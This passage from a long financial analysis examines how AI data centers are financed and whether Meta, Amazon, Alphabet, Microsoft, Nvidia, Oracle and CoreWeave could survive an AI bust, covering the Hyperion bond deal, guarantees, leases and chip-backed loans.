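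Moody's counted $969 billion of lease commitments at the five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, twice as much as a year earlier. About $660 billion of that was not yet on their balance sheets. Six months later, the unrecorded leases alone exceeded $1 trillion. The Fed's list includes two more companies, Nvidia and Broadcom, but they rent far less space than the hyperscalers.

### How Meta financed Hyperion

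Hyperion is a two-gigawatt campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, that Meta plans to open in 2029. Meta began building it in December 2024. In October 2025 it sold 80 percent to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital and kept the rest. Meta (2025) put the development cost at about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and their power, cooling and network connections but not the chips. Blue Owl's funds contributed about $7 billion in cash at the start, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture.

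Beignet, a special-purpose vehicle, issued $27.3 billion of bonds for the project, the largest investment-grade corporate bond sale in US history. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that the project is about 90 percent debt-financed, compared with about 25 percent for Meta's own balance sheet at the end of 2025. Beignet's lenders have no general claim on Meta's assets. They rely on the rent and on promises that Meta made to the venture.

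**Construction.** Meta bears the risk of delays and cost overruns. *Study*, on the blog findvalue23, reports that Meta must start paying full rent in June 2029 even if the campus isn't ready, in return for later credits, and must cover costs above 105 percent of the budget.

Meta has agreed to five consecutive four-year leases, which run until the bonds mature in 2049. It may give up all or part of the campus at each renewal, so the exit dates should fall in 2033, 2037, 2041 and 2045.

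If Meta leaves during the first 16 years, the venture sells what Meta has given up. If the sale price is below a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference, up to a cap.

The last promise, the guarantee, mattered most to lenders. Bloomberg's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025) reported that it set off a bidding war among them. S&P rated the bonds A+, one grade below Meta's own rating.

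Beignet still pays about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would have paid on ordinary bonds. That adds roughly $5.7 billion in interest over the life of the debt, which Meta covers through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts this because investors value it as a fast-growing software company and would pay less for its shares if it looked like an owner of heavily indebted buildings. Meta says it wanted the flexibility of short leases. The size of the deal may be a third reason. The bonds rose about 10 percent soon after the sale, which suggests that Beignet offered more interest than it needed to.

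### What a coverage ratio of 1.12 protects against

At Hyperion's ratio of 1.12, income can fall about 11 percent before it no longer covers payments to lenders. That margin is thin, but a long project with a fixed rent needs a smaller margin than a business whose sales vary. Weak demand for AI doesn't reduce the rent during a lease, but income would fall if Meta stopped paying or gave up part of the campus. For example, if Meta left buildings that supplied an eighth of the rent, the remaining income wouldn't cover the original payments, and Beignet would need the sale proceeds and Meta's guarantee to pay off part of the debt early.

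A similar deal in Michigan shows how little the ratio affects the rating. The $14 billion of notes for an Oracle-backed campus there have coverage of 1.14, slightly better than Hyperion's, and the lenders don't depend on Oracle renewing its lease. But KBRA rated the notes BBB, four grades lower than S&P's rating of Hyperion. The obvious difference is that Oracle is a much weaker tenant than Meta, though two agencies can also disagree about the same risk.

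### Who loses if Meta leaves

The environmental law group Earthjustice opposes the project's arrangements. Its *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC* describes who gets paid if Meta leaves and the campus is sold. The proceeds go first to bondholders and then to the owners. If the proceeds don't cover the bonds plus Blue Owl's investment and a profit on it, Meta pays the difference.

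If Beignet repays its bonds in equal yearly installments from 2029, it will still owe about $24 billion at the first exit date in 2033, $20 billion in 2037, $15 billion in 2041 and $8.5 billion in 2045. The table uses the 2033 date and an assumed guaranteed minimum of $27 billion, enough to repay the bonds and leave the owners $3 billion. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| The campus sells for | Meta pays | Bondholders receive | Owners receive |
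|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 24 | 6 |
| 20 | 7 | 24 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 24 | 3 |
| 10, and Meta cannot pay | 0 | 10 | 0 |

As long as Meta can pay, it loses a dollar for every dollar the sale price falls below the floor, just as it would if it had borrowed the money and built the campus alone. Most of any gain above the floor goes to Blue Owl's funds. The right to leave is therefore worth most to Meta when other companies want the campus, and it gives little protection in a bust.

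Bondholders lose money only if the campus sells for less than the debt and Meta doesn't cover the whole difference, either because it fails to pay or because the shortfall exceeds the cap. In the last row they lose $14 billion, or 58 percent. Meta's departure and a low sale price are likely to come together, because Meta would be most tempted to leave if its AI business had disappointed. Other cloud companies might also be giving up space then, and few buyers would want a campus in rural Louisiana.

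The timing would also hurt, because the guarantee would require a large payment soon after the sale, whereas Meta would pay rent over many years if it stayed. Meta seems able to afford this. Its guarantees had a combined maximum of about $28 billion in mid-2026, roughly an eighth of the capital spending that S&P expects from it in 2027, and it could presumably postpone much of that spending. A weaker company with the same contract could run out of cash.

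The rating agencies disagree about how to treat the guarantee. S&P, which Beignet hired to assess the deal, adds nothing to Meta's debt for it, because an outside appraiser valued the campus well above the floor. David Gonzales of Moody's told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction", and Moody's has said it may add such obligations to a company's debt. S&P's approach is reasonable while computing power is scarce and the appraisal holds. But a survival test shouldn't rely on that appraisal, because the campus might sell for less than the floor after its only tenant had decided to leave.

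### One outlook, three borrowers

At the end of October 2026, S&P changed its outlook on Meta from stable to negative. It kept the AA− rating but signaled a possible downgrade within two years. IANS's *S&P turns negative on Meta credit-rating outlook over AI spending concerns* (2026) reported that S&P expected Meta's capital spending to rise from $140 billion in 2026 to more than $225 billion in 2027. It expected debt to rise from about 0.1 times yearly earnings in 2025 to more than 1 times in 2027. S&P also thought Meta had fewer ways than its peers to earn money from AI.

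S&P then gave the same negative outlook to Beignet and to Sopaipilla, the vehicle behind a Meta campus in El Paso, Texas. Sopaipilla had raised about $12.5 billion in bonds. Meta owns 20 percent of the El Paso venture and BlackRock's funds own the rest. The two projects have different sites and majority owners but, as Schmedders points out, the same customer.

According to Clifford Chance (2026), a law firm that advised on Hyperion, when a highly rated company leases a whole campus until the bonds mature and guarantees the rent or the resale value, the bonds' rating follows the company's own. An investor who bought both Hyperion and El Paso bonds to avoid relying on one project therefore still relies on Meta for both. The new outlook didn't change either project's rent or interest payments, but it could lower the price at which investors can sell the bonds and raise the cost of Meta's next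 deal.

It also showed the limits of keeping debt off the balance sheet. Capacity's *Meta's 12bn El Paso bond exposes AI debt repricing* argued that Meta's method protects its rating and keeps its reported debt down while moving construction risk and higher borrowing costs into the vehicles. This is only partly true of Hyperion, where Meta kept the construction risk and pays the higher interest through its rent. S&P still turned negative on Meta, even though it was the more lenient of the two agencies on the guarantee.

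### Spreading risk or hiding it

Supporters of these deals say they move risk to investors who can bear it. Van Nieuwerburgh is wary of these structures but explains the argument for them. Pension funds and bond funds that don't borrow can wait decades to be repaid and are unlikely to collapse if one data center underperforms. Because the bonds are long-term, the project also doesn't have to refinance in a bad year. PREA Quarterly's *Where Are They Now?* (2026) says that investors price the largest hyperscalers' deals more like government bonds than like AI investments.

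That pricing also raises doubt about how much risk has moved. If Meta can pay, it absorbs the loss from an unwanted campus, and the bondholders have taken on little risk from AI. If Meta can't pay, everyone holding bonds from Hyperion, El Paso or Meta itself loses money at once. The deals do spread the risk of Meta's default across more investors, but ordinary bonds would have done the same at lower interest. The deals mostly add borrowed money, and a project that is 90 percent debt has very little of its owners' money to absorb losses before lenders turn to Meta.

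Critics say companies use these arrangements to conceal debt. IFR's *Hyperion irony* (2026) argues that leaving the debt off Meta's balance sheet fits poorly with investors' belief that they were largely taking on Meta's risk. Barr warned that when investors can't tell who holds a risk, a change of mood can set off a larger sell-off, because they may sell sound bonds along with doubtful ones.

The companies disclose their leases, orders and guarantees in the notes to their accounts, so "hidden" is too strong a word for much of the $3 trillion. An outsider could rebuild the Fed's total from seven filings. Hyperscalers also still borrow mainly through ordinary corporate bonds. BIS's *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) puts those bonds at just over $100 billion in 2025, nearly four times the Hyperion deal. Meta's reported debt is misleading on its own, but a professional lender has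 little excuse for relying on it alone.

Secrecy is more of a concern with the vehicles and their lenders. Beignet sold its bonds privately and doesn't have to file annual accounts with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Chicago Booth says suppliers' loans and credit guarantees are among the least transparent parts of the market, too poorly disclosed to measure reliably. According to Schmedders, Pimco had sold about half of the roughly $18 billion it had invested in Hyperion by late October. Meta's guarantee is in its public filings, but it is much harder to find out who now holds the bonds that Pimco sold.

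## Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia

All five companies would probably survive a bust that began now. Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta have large businesses that don't depend on AI, and they could stop much of their current investment within a year. Nvidia is very profitable, but its profits come from the spending that the other four would cut.

### The turn in cash flow

Amazon paid for its data centers out of its own earnings until this year, and its quarterly reports show how quickly that changed. Amounts are in billions of dollars. Investment means purchases of property and equipment, minus sale proceeds and incentives.

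| 12 months to | Operating cash flow | Investment | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 115.9 | 77.7 | 38.2 |
| September 2025 | 130.7 | 115.9 | 14.8 |
| December 2025 | 139.5 | 128.3 | 11.2 |
| March 2026 | 148.5 | 147.3 | 1.2 |
| September 2026 | 168.3 | 210.7 | −42.4 |

Amazon's business wasn't weakening. Operating cash flow rose 45 percent over the period, but investment nearly tripled. Amazon (2026) reported the highest operating margin in its history for the third quarter, and sales at its cloud unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), grew 39 percent.

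The latest quarter was worse than one would expect from the yearly figures. Moltzen (2026) calculated in *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout’s Debt Challenge* that Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion from July through September, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, a shortfall of about $35 billion. (Amazon's free cash outflow for the whole year is coincidentally also $42.4 billion.) Alphabet's free cash flow for the quarter was −$9.1 billion. It spent just over $51 billion on property and equipment, so its operations must have brought in about $42 billion, almost as much as Amazon's.

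Shareholders disliked both results. Amazon's shares fell 7 percent in after-hours trading and Alphabet's dropped sharply the next day, according to D'Innocenzio (2026) in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. Amazon still planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, a figure it had raised in July from $200 billion. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers were taking new capacity almost as fast as Amazon could install it.

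The companies have covered the shortfall by borrowing. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion and 15 billion euros between October 29 and November 5, the day investors dumped AI shares. Alphabet borrowed another 6 billion Canadian dollars two weeks later, so strong companies could still sell bonds after weak ones no longer could. But the borrowing was not cheap, with Microsoft paying 6.15 percent and Meta 7.35 percent on notes due in 2046.

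### What each company earns, owes and has promised

The table sets out the main figures for the survival test, in billions of dollars. A dash marks a missing figure, not zero.

| Company | Cash flow and investment | Bonds sold in 2026 | Largest known commitments | Guarantees for others, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | — | some, in the autumn | 329 of leases not yet commenced | about 0 |
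| Alphabet | about 42 in, 51 out (third quarter) | at least 80 | 707 of purchase contracts | 51 |
| Amazon | 168 in, 211 out (year to September) | at least 99 | — | about 0 |
| Meta | 140 out (S&P forecast for 2026) | at least 25 | — | 28 |
| Nvidia | 65 of net income (third quarter) | — | 390 of supply orders | about 109 |

The bond totals come from Brill, include bonds issued in foreign currencies, and are probably too low. Brill wrote at the end of November that Microsoft had issued no debt in 2026, but Moltzen links to a Microsoft filing for notes the company sold that autumn, so Brill's count may predate the latest sales. Some of the borrowing came early in the year, when Amazon raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt in a single quarter (Amazon, 2026).

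Most of the figures for commitments and guarantees come from Cape Fear Advisors, which took them from filings dated close to June 30. The guarantees it lists for Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Nvidia and Oracle account for its entire total of $115 billion, which implies that Microsoft and Amazon had given almost none. About $44 billion of Alphabet's guarantees are promises to support the credit of separate entities that own data centers. Nvidia's figure also includes the $105 billion guarantee it signed in August.

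These companies' recorded debt is small relative to their cash flow. The Federal Reserve's seven companies should owe $800 billion by the end of the year. Oracle accounts for roughly $130 billion of that, which leaves about $670 billion for these five and Broadcom. Projections of hyperscaler spending and of the cash shortfall imply that the five hyperscalers will generate about $700 billion from operations in 2026, and Nvidia's operating profit is running at $310 billion a year. If they stopped investing entirely, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia could in principle repay all their debt with about a year's cash.

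Their repayment dates are not a problem either. Moltzen lists bonds due in 2027 worth $5.25 billion for Amazon, $4 billion for Microsoft and $1 billion for Alphabet. If Microsoft replaces its $4 billion of 3.3 percent notes at 6.15 percent, it will pay an extra $114 million a year in interest, a negligible amount for Microsoft.

Net income is a poor guide to whether these companies can pay their bills, because it includes changes in the value of their shareholdings. Amazon reported $30.3 billion of net income for the first quarter of 2026, helped by $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in Anthropic. Those gains brought in no cash and could reverse in a bust.

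### How much investment they can stop

A company can cancel a data center at almost no cost while the project is still only a plan. Canceling becomes harder once the company has ordered chips, poured concrete or signed a lease. Suppliers and their customers seldom publish cancellation terms, so outsiders can only estimate what canceling would cost.

On a typical $41 billion campus, about $27 billion is for computing equipment, which arrives late in construction. If the owner halts the project before ordering any equipment, it avoids spending the $27 billion and loses at most the $14 billion it has put into buildings and power. If it has already ordered the equipment and must pay, say, 20 percent to cancel, it saves about $22 billion. An owner that waits until the chips arrive saves almost nothing, and would be selling the chips while many other companies were selling theirs.

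Equipment spending is the fastest to cut, probably within a few quarters. Sites under construction take longer to wind down. Leases are the least flexible, since a tenant may owe rent for 10 or 15 years on a building it no longer wants.

As a test case, suppose Amazon's AWS lost half its revenue, which is running at $184 billion a year, and Amazon saved nothing on costs. Operating cash flow would fall by $92 billion to about $76 billion. To keep investment within that amount, Amazon would have to cut the $220 billion it plans to spend by about two-thirds, to roughly its 2024 level. It probably could not cut that much at once. If half of the $220 billion were unavoidable in the first year, Amazon would be about $39 billion short, including its 2027 bond repayments, which is less than it borrowed in the first quarter of 2026.

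An AI bust would hit Amazon hard because AWS, its cloud business, supplied $17.8 billion of its $28.1 billion operating income in the third quarter. Much of AWS's work has nothing to do with AI, however, and would continue.

Customers have also committed to spend $578 billion with Amazon, mostly on AWS, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reports $578 Billion in Commitments, Keeps $220 Billion 2026 Plan* (2026). That equals about three years of AWS sales at the current pace. These commitments would soften the fall in revenue if the customers could still pay, but Amazon would collect little from an AI company that had failed.

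Microsoft has less room to cut, because so much of its future capacity is leased. Once all of its $329 billion of leases have started, they will add about $22 billion a year to its costs if they run for 15 years on average, or $33 billion if they run for 10. The hyperscalers should generate $700 billion this year. At their recent pace, Amazon and Alphabet account for nearly half of that, leaving about $370 billion for Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Oracle's share is by far the smallest, so Microsoft could almost certainly pay this rent even if the buildings stood empty.

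It is harder to predict whether managers would cut spending in time. Jassy expects AWS sales to grow about 40 percent in each of the next two years, and Amazon cannot reach that without building ahead of demand. A manager who believes the forecast will treat the first bad quarter as temporary and keep building. At Amazon's third-quarter rate of spending, every two quarters of delay in cutting would use up another $70 billion.

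### Nvidia

Nvidia builds few data centers of its own, so it has little investment to cancel, but it is at risk if its customers cancel their investments. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and net income of $65.3 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25. Sales for data centers made up about 93 percent of the revenue, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

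Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's products that quarter. Other data center customers, including neoclouds, bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's automated summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia's sales have therefore grown fastest in a group that includes many of the weakest borrowers. If that group stopped buying and hyperscalers cut their orders by a fifth, Nvidia would lose just over half its revenue.

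If Nvidia's sales halved, they would return to their level of a year earlier, when the company made a quarterly operating profit of $36 billion on revenue of $57 billion. But Nvidia has since made much larger commitments to other companies.

In August 2026 Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion for a campus that the developer SB Energy is building in Ohio, where OpenAI is to be the tenant. Nvidia must pay if the tenant becomes insolvent or fails to make up missed payments. The guarantee takes effect in stages as leases begin, then declines over 20 years. If OpenAI failed in 2027, before most of the leases had started, Nvidia would probably owe far less than the maximum.

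Nvidia has also promised that until 2032 it will buy any computing capacity CoreWeave cannot sell. The promise costs Nvidia little while customers want all of CoreWeave's capacity, but in a glut Nvidia would have to pay to use chips it had already sold. Unlike a guarantor, it would get something for its money, since it could use the capacity for its own research or resell it at the market price.

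Both promises would cost Nvidia most when its own sales were falling. OpenAI's failure would remove a large source of demand for chips and trigger the Ohio guarantee. A slump in demand for computing power would discourage CoreWeave from buying more chips and leave it with more unsold capacity for Nvidia to take. Treating these losses as unrelated would therefore understate Nvidia's risk.

The largest commitments are to suppliers. Nvidia orders chips, memory and manufacturing capacity far in advance, and these orders rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, twice as fast as revenue. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

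The table shows what would happen over a year if revenue halved and Nvidia also had to pay the full $105 billion in Ohio. It starts from third-quarter figures multiplied by four, excludes tax, and assumes Nvidia pays no dividends and buys back no shares. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | Cash from operations | After paying the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No fall in revenue | 310 | 205 |
| Revenue halves, and so do production costs | 136 | 31 |
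| Revenue halves, and production costs don't change | 78 | −27 |
| Revenue halves, and Nvidia pays for its $390 billion of supply orders over two years | about 0 | −105 |

In the second row, Nvidia pays the whole guarantee out of one year's earnings and has money left. The last row has the same revenue but is much worse, because Nvidia would be paying for parts it could not sell. Its forecast for the next quarter implies production costs of about $37 billion, so $390 billion of orders would last more than two and a half years at that rate. At half the volume, the orders would last more than five years, long after newer chips had made the parts obsolete.

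The last row is probably too pessimistic. Suppliers would have good reason to let such an important customer postpone its orders, and some of the orders may run for longer than two years. The $105 billion might also fall due as missed rent over many years. But the comparison suggests that anyone worried about Nvidia should watch its orders to suppliers more closely than its guarantees.

Nvidia can prepare for such a year while profits are high. It gave shareholders $28.1 billion through dividends and share buybacks in the third quarter. If it kept that much each quarter for a year, it would save $112 billion, slightly more than the Ohio guarantee. Its board has authorized another $227 billion of buybacks, but Nvidia doesn't have to make them.

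At the end of November, insuring $10 million of Nvidia's debt for five years cost $156,000 at the start and $100,000 a year, or about $656,000 in all. The same cover cost about $1.5 million for Oracle and $4.8 million for CoreWeave. Insuring Nvidia's debt is still expensive for a company whose quarterly profit exceeds $65 billion, which suggests that credit traders doubt the profit will last or are using the insurance to bet against AI in general.

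### What would threaten each company

Microsoft looks the safest. It pays the lowest interest of the three hyperscalers with notes due in 2046 and has given almost no guarantees. It would be in serious trouble only if its older software business went through a long decline while its AI customers abandoned the buildings it had leased for them. AI could conceivably cause both, if new products replaced office software but ran on other companies' computers.

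Alphabet has made more guarantees to other companies, but paying them in full would take less than four months of operating cash flow, so they are not dangerous alone. They would matter if data center tenants defaulted while advertising sales were falling and Alphabet still owed payments on its $707 billion of contracts. Advertising tends to fall in recessions, including any caused by an AI bust.

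Amazon depends most on continued borrowing because it has the largest known gap between cash flow and investment. If it could no longer sell bonds, it would have to cut investment quickly. It would be in real trouble only if AWS sales collapsed at the same time and its projects proved much harder to stop than assumed in the earlier example.

Meta relies on advertising and sells little computing power to other companies, so it has fewer ways to earn back the cost of an unwanted data center. It could still cancel much of the investment that S&P expects in 2027. The danger is that Meta completes that investment, advertising revenue then falls, and Meta gives up leased campuses such as Hyperion when market conditions require it to make large payments under its guarantees.

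Nvidia could get into difficulty faster than any of the other four, but only if customers cut orders sharply, suppliers insisted on payment, and OpenAI failed after most of the Ohio leases had begun. These events are connected. Even if all three happened, Nvidia would have little ordinary debt to default on unless it had borrowed heavily beforehand. Its shareholders could lose most of their money without the company failing.

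### The objection that commitments are growing faster than debt

Low debt would not be reassuring if these companies had moved their obligations elsewhere. Lichtenberg reported that the Federal Reserve found leases, contracts and guarantees had grown faster than debt at the seven companies it studied. By KBRA's count, commitments at seven large AI companies rose by about $2.6 trillion from the end of 2024, while Brill puts the increase in hyperscalers' debt at $365 billion. The groups of companies differ slightly, but commitments seem to have grown about seven times as much as debt.

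Brill defends the hyperscalers on the grounds that their yearly earnings before interest, tax and depreciation also rose, by $323 billion. That increase nearly matches the new debt but is far smaller than the new commitments.

But the companies will pay over many years. If the $1.14 trillion of leases that Cape Fear Advisors found run for 15 years and the $1.93 trillion of purchase contracts run for five, the payments come to about $460 billion a year. The hyperscalers and Nvidia together bring in about $1 trillion a year in cash before investment, so they could barely cover the payments even if that cash flow halved. If the purchase contracts fell due over three years instead, the payments would be about $720 billion a year. If cash flow also halved, the group would be more than $200 billion short each year.

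This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it counts some purchases twice. Operating cash flow is already net of items such as Alphabet's content and Nvidia's parts. The calculation also obscures differences within the group, since a surplus at Microsoft would not pay Oracle's rent.

The objection is therefore stronger as a warning about 2028 than as a reason to expect failures in 2026. Each lease a company signs turns spending it could have cancelled into rent it must pay. The companies are also sizing their commitments for rapid growth. The 30 percent yearly growth that Brill cites would more than double hyperscaler earnings in three years. If earnings stayed flat, the same commitments would take more than twice the expected share of earnings. By then, many of the data centers that Amazon or Meta could still cancel today would be finished.

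## Oracle, CoreWeave and the data center builders

Oracle, the neoclouds and the data center developers need new loans to finish the data centers they have started. If they couldn't borrow for a year, Oracle could probably survive by halting most of its construction, but CoreWeave might run out of cash within months. Most of their working data centers would stay open, because even a site that earns too little to repay its construction debt can earn far more than it costs to run.

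### Oracle

*AI Patient Zero* (Dubitsky, 2026) puts Oracle's debt at about $135 billion and its binding leases and equipment orders at another $300 billion. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) compares Oracle's BBB− rating with Microsoft's AAA, Alphabet's AA+ and Amazon's AA. Oracle's rating is six grades below Meta's and one above the BB+ that Fitch gives some of CoreWeave's loans.

Oracle's debt was 4.3 times its earnings in May, which implies yearly earnings of about $30 billion before interest, tax and depreciation. If its debt costs 5 percent a year, about $23 billion is left after interest. Oracle plans to invest up to $95 billion this fiscal year. If it could no longer borrow or get customers to prepay, and could cancel only half of that investment, it would be about $24 billion short over the year, before tax and any debt falling due. Each $10 billion of cash or undrawn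 credit would cover five months of that shortfall.

To break even, Oracle would have to cancel about three-quarters of its investment, even if it kept every existing customer. In the earlier example, Amazon needed to cut its investment by only two-thirds, even after AWS had lost half its revenue.

Empty data centers would strain Oracle more slowly. If its $260 billion of data center leases run for 17 years on average, they will cost about $15 billion a year once all of them have started. Oracle's current earnings would cover that rent and the interest on its debt, though some of those earnings come from AI customers who might be gone by then. Oracle is therefore financially weaker than the cash-rich companies but stronger than the neoclouds. Its older software business could pay for idle data centers for a while, but not for building new ones as well.

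Oracle has less use for spare data center capacity than its larger rivals. According to Dong's *标普下调甲骨文债券评级* (2026), S&P noted that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could use spare capacity for their own work if outside demand fell. OpenAI accounts for roughly $300 billion of Oracle's $664 billion in contracted revenue, or about 45 percent, so OpenAI's ability to pay matters more to Oracle than to any other hyperscaler.

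Dubitsky thinks Oracle should be rated six grades lower because its true debt is 9.3 times earnings. On earnings of $30 billion, that would mean debt of about $280 billion, which is roughly what Oracle would owe if half of its commitments counted as borrowing. Koharki (2026), in *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, also rejects the current rating. The critics are right that Oracle has little room for error, but a rating in the lowest grades would imply that default is a near-term danger, and Oracle was still selling bonds this autumn. MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026) lists it among the companies that borrowed $67 billion between late October and November 6.

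The loans behind Oracle's data centers are a worse sign. Dubitsky cites reports that an $18 billion loan for the Jupiter campus in New Mexico, which serves Oracle, traded at 90 cents on the dollar. Pimco put $10 billion into the debt of another Oracle data center in April and had sold about half by late October, according to Schmedders. Investors who can buy existing Oracle project debt at a 10 percent discount will want better terms before they finance the next campus.

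One more downgrade would make Oracle a "fallen angel", a company that has dropped from investment grade to junk. Institutions that can hold only investment-grade bonds would have to sell Oracle's. Oracle would then depend on a junk bond market that has closed to AI companies.

### CoreWeave's cash

CoreWeave is growing fast and losing money. Dina (2026), in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt*, reported third-quarter revenue of $3.66 billion, up 168 percent from a year earlier, and a net loss of $709 million. Interest expense was $846 million, about four times the company's operating income. Debt reached $46.9 billion at the end of September, up by a third from three months earlier.

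CoreWeave's full accounts (2026) show that on June 30 it had $5.5 billion of unrestricted cash and $7.5 billion of debt due within a year. Its operations brought in about $1.1 billion that quarter before customer prepayments and changes in unpaid bills, a rate of about $4.5 billion a year. It also owed about $10 billion to suppliers and others, much of it probably for equipment. The table uses these figures for a rough test of whether CoreWeave could survive if nobody lent to it, customers stopped prepaying and it ordered nothing new. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

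| What CoreWeave must pay | Payments in the year | Yearly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt falling due | 7.5 | 3 | about 22 months |
| Debt falling due and existing bills | 17.5 | 13 | about 5 months |

Collecting the $2.5 billion that customers owed would add about two months to the second case. Suppliers might also wait for payment, since Nvidia would gain little from ruining a large customer. But neither row includes rent on buildings that had not yet opened. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists $38.5 billion of payments on leases that had not started, plus about $14 billion for one more site.

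The company expected about $9 billion of customer prepayments and deposits in the three months after its November results. That is more than the cash it held in June, so customers are now among its most important sources of finance. They prepay because capacity is scarce, and they would have no reason to do so in a glut.

CoreWeave has become less dependent on one customer. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of its revenue in 2025, but during that year the largest customer's share of its contracted future revenue fell from 85 percent to no more than 35 percent. Some of the newer customers are less creditworthy than Microsoft. Both customers behind a $3.1 billion loan in May were rated below investment grade, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave's New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*.

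### How a chip-backed loan works

CoreWeave pays for most of its chips with loans tied to particular customers. A typical loan works as follows:

1. A customer signs a take-or-pay contract for computing power, often with a prepayment.
2. CoreWeave sets up an SPV to borrow the money and hold the equipment. The lenders get first claim on the SPV's assets and on its shares. If it defaults, they can take over the whole entity, which is easier than removing chips from their racks.
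3. The SPV draws the loan in stages as it buys equipment. The loan covers only part of the price, and CoreWeave finds the rest.
4. The customer's payments cover running costs, interest and repayments. CoreWeave repays its older loans of this kind in monthly or quarterly installments, and the SPVs must keep some cash in reserve.
5. CoreWeave usually guarantees the loan, so the lenders can also claim against the parent company if the SPV falls short.

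Three loans from 2026 show how much the customer matters to lenders. Interest rates are given in percentage points above the secured overnight financing rate (SOFR), a benchmark for short-term loans.

| Loan | Amount | Customers | Ratings | Interest above SOFR | Due |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | $8.5 billion | Meta | A3, A (low) | 2.25 | March 2032 |
| May | $3.1 billion | Two below investment grade | Ba2, BB+ | 4.5 | Late 2031 |
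| August | $2.6 billion | AI, financial and technology companies | Ba2, BB+ | 5.5 | September 2031 |

Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) valued the Meta contracts behind the March loan at $19 billion or more, over twice the amount borrowed. The lenders trusted Meta enough not to require a guarantee from CoreWeave. A junk-rated company could therefore borrow at investment-grade rates if it pledged payments from a strong customer.

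The lenders to the August loan have less protection. Earlier loans relied on customer contracts that lasted until the debt was due, but CoreWeave (2026) said this loan runs for about five years, while the contracts behind it average about three. The company presented the 24-month gap as evidence that lenders trust the long-term value of Nvidia's chips. But the lenders also charged for the risk. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) reported that the banks first offered the loan at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points above SOFR and had to raise that to 5.5.

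### The last 24 months

If the SPV borrows the full $2.6 billion at 9 percent and repays it in equal monthly payments over five years, it pays about $650 million a year. When the contracts end after three years, it still owes its lenders almost $1.2 billion, and no customer has yet agreed to pay for the chips beyond that point.

The lenders are unaffected if the customers renew at the old price, but a fairly small price cut could leave too little cash to cover the loan payments. The loan terms require a debt service coverage ratio of at least 1.35 from the end of 2026 at the latest. At that minimum, cash flow can fall by 26 percent before it no longer covers the payments. If running costs start at 40 percent of rental income and don't change, a 16 percent cut in rental prices would use up that margin.

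The lenders could then seize the chips. If the loan covered 80 percent of the equipment's cost, the equipment cost $3.25 billion and would now have to sell for about 36 percent of that to repay the lenders in full. Amounts in the table are in billions of dollars.

| Resale value, as a share of cost | Sale proceeds | Lenders recover | Lenders' loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.63 | 100% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 69% | 0.37 |
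| 10% | 0.33 | 28% | 0.86 |

CoreWeave's guarantee covers the loss if the company is healthy. But if used chips are worth only 10 percent of their cost, CoreWeave's other loans probably have the same problem, and the guarantee becomes one more claim on a bankrupt company.

The August loan pays one percentage point more than the May loan, which has the same ratings. Over five years, the extra point earns lenders about $70 million, which would compensate them for the risk of a $370 million loss if the chance of that loss were below roughly one in five. The comparison is rough because the loans have different customers and market conditions changed between May and August.

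### What a used chip is worth

Nobody knows how long current AI chips will earn money. Advait Arun told PREA Quarterly that estimates of their physical life range from about three to five years, and that resale values are under constant pressure because Nvidia and AMD release new chips every year. A working chip can still lose most of its value if a newer one does the same job with much less electricity.

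CoreWeave's accounts assume a longer life for its chips. It recorded $2.4 billion of depreciation in 2025 and owned about $15 billion of technology equipment on average, which implies that it writes off its chips over about six years. With a four-year life, its depreciation in the second quarter of 2026 would have been about $700 million higher and its loss would have more than doubled. The choice of accounting life doesn't change CoreWeave's cash, so it doesn't itself affect the runway, but it does affect how much an outsider should trust the $47 billion value that the company gave its property and equipment in June.

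The best evidence that chips have long useful lives is that customers still want old ones. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in November 2025 that the company had rented out a batch of H100s, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2022, at 95 percent of the original price after their previous contract ended. In August 2026 he told analysts that near-term capacity was "effectively sold out", according to Fortune's *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites sold out capacity* (2026). CoreWeave also said that shorter contracts often have higher prices, which would be surprising if customers expected a glut.

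All of this evidence comes from a company that borrows against its chips and so has an interest in their resale value. Amazon, which depends less on that value, cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five in 2025, citing faster change in AI technology. Chip prices during a shortage are also a poor guide to prices in a bust, when many lenders would be selling at once. That makes Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity valuable, but Nvidia's ability to keep it would depend on its own finances in the same bust.

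Neither 95 percent of the original price nor zero is a safe assumption for a survival test.

### Developers and the junk bond market

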